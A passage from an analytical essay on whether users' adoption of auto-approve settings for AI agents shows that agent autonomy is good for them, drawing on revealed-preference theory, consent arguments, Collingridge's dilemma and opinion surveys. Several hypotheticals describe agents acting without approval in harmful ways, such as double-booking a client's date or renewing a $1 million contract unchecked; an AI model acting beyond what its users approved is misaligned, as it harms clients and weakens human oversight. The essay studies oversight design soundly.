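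The evidence for the policy advice is weaker. The success rate covers only the hardest tasks, but the number of interventions is averaged over all sessions, so the rise in success and the drop in interventions may have happened largely in different sessions. Claude judged how difficult each task was and whether it had succeeded. The study also had no comparison group of staff who had to approve everything, so it cannot show which errors those approvals would have caught.

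The overhang is even harder to measure. Anthropic acknowledges that the two durations are not directly comparable, because METR's five hours is the time a human would need and the 42 minutes is the time the agent ran. An agent that did five hours' worth of human work in 40 minutes would leave no overhang. METR's estimate is also for tasks that the model fails half the time. Few people would want to leave an agent alone with such tasks, so some of the apparent lag may be good judgement by users.

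Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells Claude Code, which would be slower and less attractive if users had to approve every action. It also takes part in making the rules, and in March 2026 it filed comments on AI agent security with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST (Anthropic, 2026). This does not make its argument wrong, and the company published most of the caveats that weaken it. But outsiders cannot rerun the analysis on the underlying sessions, and a finding that users needed more approval prompts would have been expensive for Anthropic to act on.

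### Permissionless innovation and adoption figures in policy

In policy debates, appeals to uptake often accompany an older idea called permissionless innovation. Its best-known advocate is Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his position that experimentation should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. Thierer contrasts this with a precautionary approach, under which innovators need approval first. The permission here is the government's, so a developer could release an agent without official approval and still design it to ask its user before every purchase.

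In R Street Institute's *Bottling Up Innovation, Adam Thierer’s Fight for Technological Freedom*, Thierer presents permissionless innovation as a matter of freedom. That reasoning does not depend on uptake and would apply equally to a product with ten users. It shares Hayek's distrust of central decisions, and LSE's *Defending technological dynamism* announces a Thierer lecture that includes Hayek's lessons for AI policy. Uptake strengthens the case in practice, because restricting a product that millions of people use takes something away from them, and whoever proposes the restriction has more to justify.

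In testimony to a House committee in May 2025, Thierer supported a moratorium on state and local AI regulation, partly to give the AI market time to grow, and argued that existing laws can already address many of the harms. *Congress Must Clear the Runway for American AI Innovation*, from the trade group NetChoice, similarly calls for policy grounded in permissionless innovation, with restrictions on demonstrable harms. CCIA, another trade group, objected to state rules because they could slow adoption. Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that overriding those rules would save the federal government about $600 billion.

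The same concern came up when NIST asked for comments on agent security. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, reported wide agreement that security worries are a barrier to adoption. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) describes a group of trade associations that asked for voluntary, non-prescriptive guidance, citing the economic benefits at stake. One of them, the Consumer Technology Association, put these benefits at $450 billion to $650 billion in annual revenue by 2030.

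Zuckerberg treats use as evidence that a product is valuable, whereas the trade groups in these filings treat adoption as a goal and ask the government to remove whatever slows it. If adoption is already the goal, any increase counts as a success, so the increase cannot also be evidence that the goal was a good one.

Some companies that sell software to businesses, including ServiceNow, Docusign, Intuit and Okta, asked for more human checks on consequential actions, according to Technology Policy Institute. Docusign gave the example of an agent that renews a $1 million contract without a checkpoint. These companies also profit when customers adopt agents, so their filings suggest that a commercial interest in uptake does not always lead companies to prefer fewer approvals. Their position is also compatible with voluntary guidance, which could recommend such checks.

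The more careful policy papers mention adoption but rest their case on other evidence. Fruits and Stout (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, begin by noting that nearly 40% of American adults under 65 reported using AI tools by late 2024, and that these tools had spread faster than personal computers or the internet had at a comparable stage. To support their recommendation of targeted enforcement of existing law over broad new regulation, they rely mainly on trials, where the time taken to complete tasks such as writing, customer support and programming fell by 15% to more than 50%.

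Trials are much better evidence of usefulness than adoption figures, because they compare people who have the tool with people who don't. But the trials Fruits and Stout describe mostly tested chatbots and coding assistants that a person directs, so they provide little evidence about the value of removing that person's approval. In one experiment with consultants, AI made results worse on a task just beyond its abilities, because people relied on plausible but wrong answers. Fruits and Stout argue that companies can deal with this through training and verification, and that a broad rule would also raise costs where AI works well. Their argument is close to Hayek's, with the firm as the "man on the spot" who knows the local circumstances.

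Will Rinehart, another free-market analyst, reached a more cautious view of agents from similar evidence. His *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026) reviewed trials and adoption surveys for a Senate committee, and drew no conclusion from the spread of AI about whether it is desirable. He described the gains as large but uneven, and recommended better data and planning for several possible futures. He also warned that agents in finance could act faster than humans can oversee them, and that banks using agents built on the same models might all react to a market signal in the same way at once. Each bank could have good reasons to adopt such an agent, and the number of banks using one would not indicate the danger.

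## The case that choices reveal welfare only under certain conditions

Defenders of the argument from uptake rely on an old practice in economics of judging what is good for people by what they choose. Many economists and philosophers accept choices as evidence about welfare but think a choice means little on its own. Before concluding that auto-approve is good for the photographer because she turned it on, they would ask what else she could have picked, what she believed about the agent, whether she was paying attention and how she came to want what she wants.

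### What consistent choices reveal

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938, but welfare was not his main concern. Economists at the time explained purchases by preferences or "utility", a kind of satisfaction nobody knew how to measure. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Samuelson wanted to remove such unobservable things from economics and work from choices alone.

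That is only possible if choices follow a pattern. Samuelson's condition, the weak axiom of revealed preference, requires that someone who has chosen x when y was available never chooses y when x is available. If the photographer picks auto-approve over a setting that asks first whenever she opens the menu, an economist can say that she prefers auto-approve and predict her choice next week. If she picks auto-approve on Monday and ask-first on Tuesday, with both available each time, she violates the axiom, and the economist cannot assign her a stable preference. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that a stronger version of the condition yields everything the older theory had implied about demand.

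The axiom does not require that a choice be good for the person who makes it. Someone who harms herself in the same way every day satisfies it. "Preference" here is a technical term for a pattern in choices, while in everyday speech it means something closer to a judgement that one thing is better than another. Several philosophers have recently defended the technical usage for economics, though Beck rejects it. Adopting it would not help the argument from uptake. If "she prefers autonomy" only means "she chooses autonomy", the second step of the argument becomes true by definition, and the argument depends entirely on the third step, from preference to welfare.

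### Choosing for reasons other than one's own good

Amartya Sen criticised inferring welfare from choice in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). As he later summarised his point, the revealed-preference approach leaves out other ways of learning about people's welfare, such as asking them. It also presumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which the chooser's own welfare may be only one.

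Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, added that the theory's definitions make everyone look self-interested, because an egoist and an altruist both appear to maximise their own utility if they choose consistently. To separate them, Sen distinguished sympathy from commitment. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, explains that a person feels sympathy when other people's welfare affects her own, whereas commitment can lead her to act against her own welfare because she thinks she ought to.

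Suppose the photographer turns on auto-approve so that anxious couples get an answer at weekends. If their relief makes her happy, she gains from the setting. If she turns it on out of duty and then spends her Sundays worrying about what the agent has promised, she may be worse off. The usage data would look the same in both cases.

A sense of duty can also make uptake understate the benefits of autonomy. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim, 2008) describes someone who splits money fairly to avoid guilt, but who would be happier if somebody else imposed an unfair split in his favour. Offering him the chance to hand over the decision would not reveal this, because he would still feel responsible for the outcome. The photographer might likewise approve every message because she would feel negligent if she didn't, yet be happier with a product that never gave her the option.

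Choices also depend on what other options are available. In an example of Sen's that Osmani retells, a guest declines the last apple to avoid looking greedy, but takes an apple when there are several. An observer who records only whether the guest took an apple sees an inconsistency, although the guest's aims are the same both times. Similarly, a programmer may avoid the most permissive permission setting because colleagues would think it reckless, then choose it once the company adds an even more permissive one. Use of that setting would rise although nobody had changed their mind about what agents should do unsupervised.

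### Choosing with mistaken beliefs

In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. His best-known objection is that a person's choices depend on what she believes as well as what she wants. Beck illustrates this with Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi thinking it is avocado cream. An observer who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about what she will choose to eat next.

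The photographer makes the same kind of mistake if she turns on auto-approve thinking the agent will still ask before it spends more than $100. Her choice reveals a preference for an agent with a spending limit, which hers lacks. Economists often avoid this difficulty by assuming that consumers know what they are buying. That assumption is reasonable for apples, which people buy often and taste straight away. It is much less safe for an agent whose mistakes may turn up weeks later in someone else's inbox. How much users actually know about their agents is a separate empirical question.

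### Coming to want what is available

Even a well-informed choice can rest on what Jon Elster calls an adaptive preference, one that the person formed because she had no better option. *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, starts from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If welfare is the satisfaction of wants, the fox loses nothing by going without. But he thinks the grapes are sour only because he cannot have them, so his opinion is a poor justification for keeping them from him.

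The preface to the 2016 edition of Elster's *Sour Grapes* sets out two of his objections to the view that satisfying an adaptive preference, one shaped by what a person can get, is good enough. First, if people's wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so their wants could not help anyone choose between policies. Second, the fox who stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach would still have been better off with them.

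Suppose the photographer first wanted an agent that would handle routine matters and check with her about anything odd. The products she can afford either prompt her about everything or never prompt her. After a few months with one that never prompts, she says she never really cared about being asked. Her satisfaction is genuine, but it is weak evidence that she would turn down the agent she originally wanted. The same doubt applies to people who say they would never trust an agent with money when no trustworthy one is on sale.

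However, adapting to circumstances is not always a mistake. Someone who gives up on one career and comes to love another has no reason to distrust her new preference. Some philosophers therefore consider how the person herself judges the preference. A natural test is whether she would still endorse it if she knew how she had acquired it.

A product can also shape preferences by changing what its users can do. After the agent has written every quote for a year, the photographer may have forgotten her own pricing rules and find writing quotes unpleasant. Keeping the agent may now be her best option, but her current preference for it is almost no evidence that she is better off than if she had kept writing her own quotes.

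### Which choices to count

If some choices are poor guides to welfare, one response is to leave them out. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give a method for doing this while keeping choice as the basis of welfare. They describe each choice by the available options and by its "ancillary conditions", which are features such as the time of day or the default that may affect what a person does but have no bearing on how good the options are for her. They then define

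x P* y if she never chooses y when x is available

where "never" covers every choice situation that counts. When her choices conflict, neither option beats the other.

Suppose the photographer picks ask-first on Sunday mornings and auto-approve late on weeknights. Her choices alone don't show which setting is better for her. Bernheim and Rangel would discard a set of choices if there were evidence that she had misunderstood her options because she had overlooked or forgotten something, predicted the consequences wrongly or been slow to learn from experience. If the weeknight screen hid the fact that auto-approve covers payments, they would discard her weeknight choices, and the remaining choices would favor ask-first. If she had read and understood the screen and chosen auto-approve to free up her evening, their test for misunderstanding would give no reason to discard either set of choices.

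They define a mistake as a choice made in a suspect situation and contradicted by the person's choices in sounder situations. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. These visitors avoid cars whenever they notice them, so we infer that they failed to notice the traffic, not that they wanted to be hit.

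### Users who disagree with themselves

People's choices can conflict with their welfare even when they understand everything about those choices. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a guest at a party who eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, even though the guest hopes someone will take it away. Online platforms are in the host's position because they observe how long people stay but not whether they are glad they stayed.

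In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. The user looks at items such as videos one after another. With probability p, an item hooks the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides whether to leave. While that self is interested, items are worth v each on average, and after each one it stays interested with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing. If the user visits at all, the expected results are

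items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items the forward-looking self wanted, and the second covers the extra items the impulsive self added. The extra items lengthen the session and reduce its benefit. The forward-looking self decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected net benefit is negative. The table gives the results for invented values of W = 1, v = 1.4 and q = 0.9.

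| Chance that an item hooks the impulsive self (p) | Items per session | Net benefit per session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0, because the user stays away | 0 |

If a platform made its content steadily harder to put down (raising p), sessions would grow from 10 items to 14 and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, the longest sessions are always the ones that leave the user with no net benefit. But sessions can also reach 14 items because the content has become more interesting (a higher q). With p at zero and q at about 0.93, the user's net benefit would be 5.6. Session length alone therefore does not distinguish a user who gains 5.6 from one who gains nothing. This problem arises even though Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to help its users.

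The model describes media use and applies only partly to agents, since a video takes up the user's time but an agent that runs for an hour may save her an hour. The closest parallel is clicking "don't ask again" in the middle of a task, which removes an annoyance immediately but has drawbacks that come later. A company that judged its agent by the number of such clicks would have the same problem as the media platform. The model also supports a modest version of the case for uptake. Because the forward-looking self decides whether to come back, anyone who keeps returning expects to gain at least as much as from doing something else. If users' expectations are accurate, continued use is therefore fair evidence that having the agent is better than not having it, but much weaker evidence that more autonomy is better than less.

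In *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, Michael Schrage, a researcher at the MIT Sloan School of Management, applies the idea of conflicting selves to agents. He describes a chief financial officer who clears 17 recommendations from agents after midnight before an earnings call. An exhausted self who wants an empty queue is making decisions for the strategic self who set the quarter's priorities. In Schrage's view, an agent can be perfectly faithful and still serve the wrong self, because by default it follows whichever self is giving the instructions. An officer who revises one recommendation in 17 is deferring about 94% of the time, but Schrage notes that this figure does not show whether an expert is trusting a well-tuned agent or a tired person has stopped thinking.

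Schrage proposes a charter, a set of standing instructions that the user writes at a calm moment. Suppose the officer's charter says to flag any vendor renewal that costs over 5% more. If he tells the agent at 11 p.m. to push one through, the agent records the conflict and raises it with him. Schrage's paper presents an argument but no data, and he concedes that people may not want this much self-examination. He writes that agents that simply get things done "may be more mercy than menace", so he would reserve charters for consequential decisions.

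Kleinberg and colleagues treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the person's real ones. Schrage says no self has final authority, but he defers to commitments people make after reflection and at some distance from temptation, which in practice is nearly the same position. Bernheim and Rangel are more doubtful. Some people think a choice made in advance is the better guide because it escapes temptation, while others think we appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and overthink it from a distance. On Sunday the photographer resolves to read every reply before it goes out. By Wednesday she has found the replies duller than she expected. Her impatience may be a lapse, or it may reflect better information about how burdensome the prompts are.

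### Four conditions

To support the claim that autonomy is good for users, uptake should reflect their informed preferences, meaning what they would choose if they knew the relevant facts and had thought about them. The criticisms above suggest four conditions under which uptake is more likely to reflect those preferences.

1. Users have real alternatives. They can choose something between a prompt for every action and no prompts at all, and they can refuse autonomy without losing their job or the whole product. A user with only two bad settings reveals which one she dislikes less.
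2. Users' beliefs are accurate where it matters. They need a roughly correct idea of what the agent may do, how often it goes wrong and what its errors cost. A false belief does no damage here if correcting it would leave the choice unchanged.
3. Users pay attention when they choose. They need not watch every action, since one careful decision can cover a thousand routine emails. But they need to think again when the agent gains a new tool or starts on a different kind of work.
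4. The product has not produced the preference. Experience with an agent can properly change what someone wants by teaching her what it does well. The change is less informative if it comes from resignation, a habit that the design encourages or the loss of a skill that she would need in order to go back.

Some users meet these conditions better than others. A programmer who lists the commands an agent may run without asking has many alternatives, has thought about the choice, and often finds out within minutes when a command fails. A programmer who clicks "don't ask again" to get past the fifth prompt in a row gives much weaker evidence, even if both end up with the same settings. An employee whose company turns on auto-approve for everyone has made no choice.

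Sen's objection holds even when all four conditions are met. A person with good options, true beliefs, full attention and preferences of her own can still choose out of duty and be worse off. This is probably a minor worry for most decisions about permission prompts, but it is a reason to ask people how the arrangement is working out for them.

### How far uptake should move an opinion

A doubtful choice still has some value as evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much. Here D is the narrower hypothesis that autonomy is good for the users who grant it, and U is a rise in auto-approval:

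odds on D after seeing U = odds on D before × P(U | D) / P(U | not D)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which leaves the odds unchanged when it equals 1.

Suppose, using purely illustrative numbers, that an observer starts out thinking it 50% likely that autonomy is good for users, which is odds of 1 to 1. She thinks auto-approval would rise with probability 0.9 if autonomy were good for users and 0.8 if it were not, because permission prompts are tedious either way. If she then sees auto-approval rise, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. Her odds become 1.125 to 1, and her belief that autonomy is good for users moves from 50% to 53%.

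Now suppose researchers carry out an error audit, in which users go through a random sample of what their agents did without asking and mark anything they would have refused. The observer thinks a good result has probability 0.6 if D is true and 0.2 if it is false. That ratio is 3. If the result is good, her odds rise to 3.375 to 1, and her belief to 77%. The audit alone would have taken her from 50% to 75%, so the rise in auto-approval accounts for only about two percentage points of the final figure. A bad result would have lowered her belief from 53% to 36%. (Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether D is true. Users who judged their agents leniently because they had already decided to trust them would break that assumption.)

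The four conditions matter because they make auto-approval less likely to rise if autonomy is bad for users. If people had good alternatives, knew their agents' error rates and thought about their settings, many would avoid a harmful level of autonomy. If this lowered the probability from 0.8 to 0.3, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and the same increase in auto-approval would be as informative as the audit.

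Having many users does not solve the problem if they all choose for the same reason. A million such users may provide little more evidence than a small sample of them. If 20 groups of users adopted auto-approve for entirely separate reasons, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, the combined ratio would be about 10.5, and belief in D would reach 91%. But if all 20 groups were reacting to the same tedious prompts, the other 19 would add little to the evidence from the first.

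With her original numbers, the observer would learn more if uptake failed to rise than if it rose. The probability of no rise is 0.1 if D is true and 0.2 if D is false, so seeing no rise would halve her odds on D and lower her belief in it from 50% to 33%. When nearly everything pushes people towards fewer prompts, keeping the prompts is stronger evidence than dropping them.

### Who decides which choices count

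Critics say this approach lets experts dismiss any choice they dislike. *Amartya Sen as Paternalist*, published by the IEA, a British free-market think tank, accuses Sen of paternalism for holding that people with few options may lower their expectations, so that their choices do not always reflect their best interests. In the case of agents, the worry is that a regulator could call every contented user of auto-approve ill-informed or inattentive and then restore the approval prompts for the users' own good.

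A person can doubt that a choice is good evidence of welfare without wanting to overrule it. Bernheim gives three possible reasons for deferring to people's choices: choices are good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deference tends to produce better government, and people's choices deserve respect in themselves. Someone who accepts either of the last two reasons can defend the photographer's freedom to use auto-approve without claiming that it is good for her.

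There is still a danger of abuse, because somebody has to decide which choices are suspect. Leaving this to the user does not fully solve the problem. She can report that she misunderstood a setting, and Bernheim and Rangel accept such reports as evidence, but they point out that asking people which of their conflicting choices should count only produces another choice. If the photographer answers on a quiet Sunday, she is again answering from a distance, and that cannot settle whether the Sunday view or the Wednesday view is the better guide.

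As a safeguard, Bernheim and Rangel limit the grounds for discarding a choice. Evidence from outside a person's choices, such as a test of what she knows, can show that she misunderstood her options, but it cannot be used to replace her aims with somebody else's. Anyone who disputes a decision to discard some choices can redo the analysis with those choices included and see whether the conclusion changes. Bernheim and Rangel allow outsiders more say when nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia, but even then they suggest looking to the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. Few users of agents are near that point, so the obvious remedy is to correct the misunderstanding and let them choose again. If the photographer sees an audit of her agent's mistakes, has a setting that requires her approval only for payments, and still prefers full auto-approve,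 nobody using this method has grounds for calling her choice a mistake.

Companies can abuse the test as easily as regulators can, by counting only the choices that suit them. A firm does this if it accepts every decision to turn prompts off as a considered preference but attributes every decision to keep them on to habit or ignorance. Anthropic's idea of a "deployment overhang" comes close to this, because it treats users' caution as unused potential. Both cautious and permissive users may be wrong about their agents' error rates, so a fair test would check both groups' beliefs in the same way. It would also help if researchers set the criteria for discarding choices before they saw which conclusion those criteria favoured.

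## The case that autonomy levels are for the public to decide

If the photographer chooses auto-approve when fully informed, her choice is good evidence about what suits her, but not about what suits the couple whose Saturday her agent promised to somebody else. Most people have not made a choice like hers. In a survey by the consultancy EY (2026), 16% of respondents worldwide reported that they had used AI that acts for them without human intervention in the past six months. The rest may still receive emails from such AI or apply for jobs with companies that use it.

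Some critics of the argument from uptake conclude that the public should decide how much autonomy agents get, even if every user is well informed. They argue that users cannot consent for other people, that buying differs from voting, and that a technology is hard to change once it is widespread.

### Accepting risks on other people's behalf

The photographer can accept the risk that her agent will waste $400 of her money on the wrong train ticket, but she cannot accept a risk on her clients' behalf. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example involving privacy. An agent with access to phone conversations and social media could publish intimate details without the consent of the people involved. Perhaps only one person on a call chose to use the agent.

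Counting other people's losses also changes the earlier sum for permission prompts, which included only the photographer's own loss, L. If a mistake costs other people E as well, a prompt is worth having for everyone taken together when

q × d × (L + E) > c

With the earlier figures for routine replies (q = 0.001, d = 0.5, L = $100, c = 50 cents), the prompt costs her 50 cents and saves her only 5, so she drops it. If the average mistake also costs a client $1,500, the prompt saves 0.001 × 0.5 × $1,600, or 80 cents in total, which is more than it costs. But 75 of those 80 cents go to her clients, and she pays the full cost of the prompt herself.

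The consent argument does not depend on the result of this sum. In *At the Shrine of Our Lady of Fatima* (1981), the philosopher Mark Sagoff describes a meeting in Lewiston, New York, where the federal government had buried radioactive waste from the Manhattan Project. A speaker suggested that the residents would choose to live near the site if they knew the science and were deciding in a free market, but the residents wanted to hear why the sacrifice was legitimate. A company makes the same kind of argument as the speaker when it defends automated replies by saying that clients would accept them if they knew the error rate. The company may be right, but its clients have not actually made that choice.

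Taken literally, though, the argument would forbid almost everything. The photographer also puts strangers at risk when she drives to a wedding, and nobody thinks she needs their consent. Driving is acceptable largely because everyone follows the same rules, most people benefit, and victims can claim compensation. The consent argument shows that her permission to impose risks has to come from shared rules, not from her own willingness to take them, but it doesn't show that the rules must be new or strict. Thierer's view that existing law can deal with many of the harms could be adequate if the couple can find out what went wrong and who owes them money.

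### Purchases and votes

Sagoff mainly argued against the idea that public policy should follow what people are willing to pay for. He argued that we act as consumers to get what we want for ourselves, and as citizens to achieve what we think is right or best for the community. He used his own behaviour as evidence that these aims conflict. He drove too fast but wanted the police to enforce the speed limit. He bought drinks in disposable bottles but urged his state senator to outlaw them. He hated the bus but voted for candidates who promised to tax petrol to pay for public transport.

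The photographer could likewise use auto-approve every day and vote for a law that requires human approval before any agent signs a contract. Her use of auto-approve would not show that she opposes such a law. The two choices can be consistent, because if she alone approved contracts by hand, she might lose work to faster competitors, whereas the law would slow them down too.

An economist could still explain that case in terms of preferences, by saying that the person in it prefers a world in which everyone follows the rule. Sagoff made a more radical claim. O'Neill's *The Economy of the Earth*, a review of Sagoff's later book, describes it as the charge of a "category mistake". A judgement about what is right can be correct or mistaken, and people defend it with reasons, so how much they would pay for it is irrelevant. Sagoff noted that nobody asks economists how much they would pay for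 their belief that policy should be efficient. If someone thinks that no machine should decide who gets parole, pointing out how many parole boards use one does not address their objection.

Sagoff was content to let markets settle trivial matters, such as how many yo-yos to make compared with frisbees. Whether the photographer's agent may rename her files without asking is about as trivial, but whether an employer's agent may reject job applicants affects people's livelihoods and their idea of fair treatment. Sagoff's distinction is therefore a reason for the public, rather than the market, to decide how much autonomy agents have in some uses, but not to set a single level for all of them.

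Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, agrees with much of this but thinks Sagoff misplaces the line between citizens' values and consumers' preferences. In Keat's view, a society values both protecting nature and pursuing consumption, and its members have to settle the conflict between the two as citizens. On that account, convenience belongs in the public debate about agents. Someone who votes to restrict agents has to consider the hour a day that auto-approve saves the photographer, and usage data are part of the evidence for how much people value such savings.

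Keat also separates two complaints about a polluted river. One person has lost a view she enjoyed, and another thinks the pollution is wrong whether or not it affects him. A client who finds an agent's emails cold is making the first kind of complaint, and better emails would satisfy her. They would not satisfy a client who thinks a person should be accountable for every promise made to him.

### The cost of waiting

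A cautious government that accepts all this but waits until agents are common enough to show what harm they do may find them hard to change by then. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), writing, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*). By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that a technology's effects become evident only as companies deploy it, expand it and build it into social and economic life, which also makes it hard to control.

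A company can change an agent's settings overnight, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's default, but the dilemma still applies because businesses adapt to those settings. A firm that has let its approvers go cannot bring back human review with a software update, and a supplier may start to expect replies within seconds at any hour. Cars similarly became far harder to restrict once cities had spread out around them.

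The period when change is easy can also be short. In 2025 Mitchell and colleagues wrote that technology companies had held back from releasing agents that make purchases autonomously, for fear that one might drain a user's bank account. By September 2026 Meta and OpenAI had both launched agents that can buy things. Very few people let them do so yet, so a rule about agents' spending would disrupt little today. If the government waits for heavy use before deciding whether a rule is needed, any rule it then makes will take something away from millions of customers.

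Legislators who act early are guessing, and a bad rule can also become entrenched, defended by its own compliance industry. So the dilemma doesn't show that early rules are better. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that let people discover mistakes quickly and undo them easily. For agents, that might mean requiring every product to keep a working approval mode and every hospital to keep staff who can take over, while leaving most levels of autonomy legal. It would also mean reviewing the rules after a fixed period.

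### The case against building fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face go much further. They argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. These agents are the fifth and highest level on their scale. At the first level, a model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths a programmer laid down. At the third, it chooses tools and how to use them, and at the fourth, it also decides which steps to take and when to stop. Humans still determine what functions exist at all four of these lower levels.

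They collected claims about agents from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, sorted them by the values at stake, and reasoned about how greater autonomy affects each value. They found that more autonomy brings more risk to privacy, safety and security, while for assistiveness, efficiency and relevance, the benefits grow along with the risks. They conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit" and many foreseeable harms, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance.

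The premise that risk grows as people cede control is plausible if everything else stays the same, because each approval is a chance to catch a mistake. But Mitchell and colleagues support it with reasoning rather than incident counts, and the size of the increase depends on how good the lost check was. For example, a prompt that the photographer approves without reading protects nobody. The risk also depends on what the agent replaces. Handing bomb disposal to a robot, one of their own examples of a benefit, makes people safer.

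Their claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit is harder to accept. They find several benefits that grow with autonomy and do not explain why these should disappear at the last level. Their definition of full autonomy is also unclear. Their scale describes the top level simply as a model that creates and executes new code, which coding agents do every day. If those agents count as fully autonomous, their heavy use is evidence against the claim, since programmers presumably get something out of them. If the phrase "beyond predefined constraints" in the definition excludes an agent confined to a test environment, this objection fails, but the proposal applies to far fewer products.

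The paper is most convincing about rare, catastrophic errors. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when computer systems indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and people discovered the error only by checking one warning system against another. No amount of satisfied use on ordinary days would have shown that it was safe to remove the people doing the checking. The example supports human control over weapons and perhaps power grids, but it is a poor guide to how much autonomy an agent should have in managing someone's email.

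### What users want from the law

In June 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins University published a survey of 2,122 American adults. The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026) quotes their summary that people want "the legal right to interact with another person, rather than an algorithm". Support for that right was 79% in medical and mental health care and in cases where an AI "decides against you", 76% in legal proceedings, 74% in education and essential services, and 73% in government. Christopher Honey, one of the researchers, said he was surprised that daily users and people with a positive view of AI wanted regulation too.

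These answers fit the consent argument well because they come from people imagining themselves subject to a system that a hospital or court has chosen. They are less relevant to what someone may let her own agent do.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) breaks down opinions on government regulation of AI by how much people use AI. In June and July 2026, a probability-based panel of 1,320 American adults chose one of three answers to describe how much the government had done "to regulate artificial intelligence (AI)."

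| Use of AI in the past month | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 71% | 15% | 13% |
| Once or twice, or a few times | 70% | 21% | 8% |
| Many times, or almost every day | 63% | 29% | 6% |

Heavy users are somewhat more content with current policy than non-users, but the eight-point gap in the first column is within sampling error. Ten times as many heavy users want more regulation as want less, so it would be wrong to infer from their behaviour that they want the government to stay out.

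However, someone who supports "regulating AI" might want to ban deepfakes but leave agents alone. Other surveys measure views on autonomy more directly. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 27% of 5,154 American adults surveyed in July 2026 used AI every day, yet fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or priority for medical treatment. The sample was not random, though the researchers weighted it to match the population. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, which covers more than a thousand people in several world regions, about eight in ten preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, even if asking made the agents slower.

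People can want rules on AI without trusting those who would write them. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 34% of the public said they would trust their member of Congress's judgement on AI regulation over that of an AI company's chief executive, 26% said the reverse, and 40% were unsure. The heaviest users preferred the executive by 44% to 34%. AI companies, including Anthropic and Microsoft, sponsored the gala at which the network presented the poll. A regulator outside Congress may be more popular, since MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters want a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

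### Cheap answers, majorities and bans

Defenders of uptake reply that survey respondents give up nothing by answering as they do. People who ask for a human in every hospital don't have to pay for one or join a longer queue. This is a fair criticism of most of these polls. Even the Collective Intelligence Project's question, which mentioned slower performance, didn't make anyone wait. But such answers can exaggerate enthusiasm for agents as well as caution. In surveys by the logistics company Radial, described in Chain Store Age's *Consumer use of Agentic AI shopping assistants lags interest*, 58% of consumers were open to ordering through an AI assistant and 6% had done it. Voters also give up almost nothing when they cast a ballot, so a critic who dismisses polls for this reason needs to explain why elections deserve more respect.

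Some people whose own work is slowed by human oversight still choose it, much as the polls would suggest. eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* cites a survey of AI engineers in which 65% of teams using agents let them write data only with a human in the loop, while 25% gave them full autonomy.

Another weakness of polls is that people answer before they have thought about the subject. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes an attempt to fix this. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India received briefing materials vetted by outside groups, questioned experts and talked in small groups. They favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to those too if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. Because an agent that needs final approval has less autonomy, the participants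 were accepting a wider range of tasks in exchange for tighter control, although Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* presents this as openness to agent autonomy. The forum's support for approval requirements is a little more persuasive because Meta and several other companies that sell or use agents collaborated on it.

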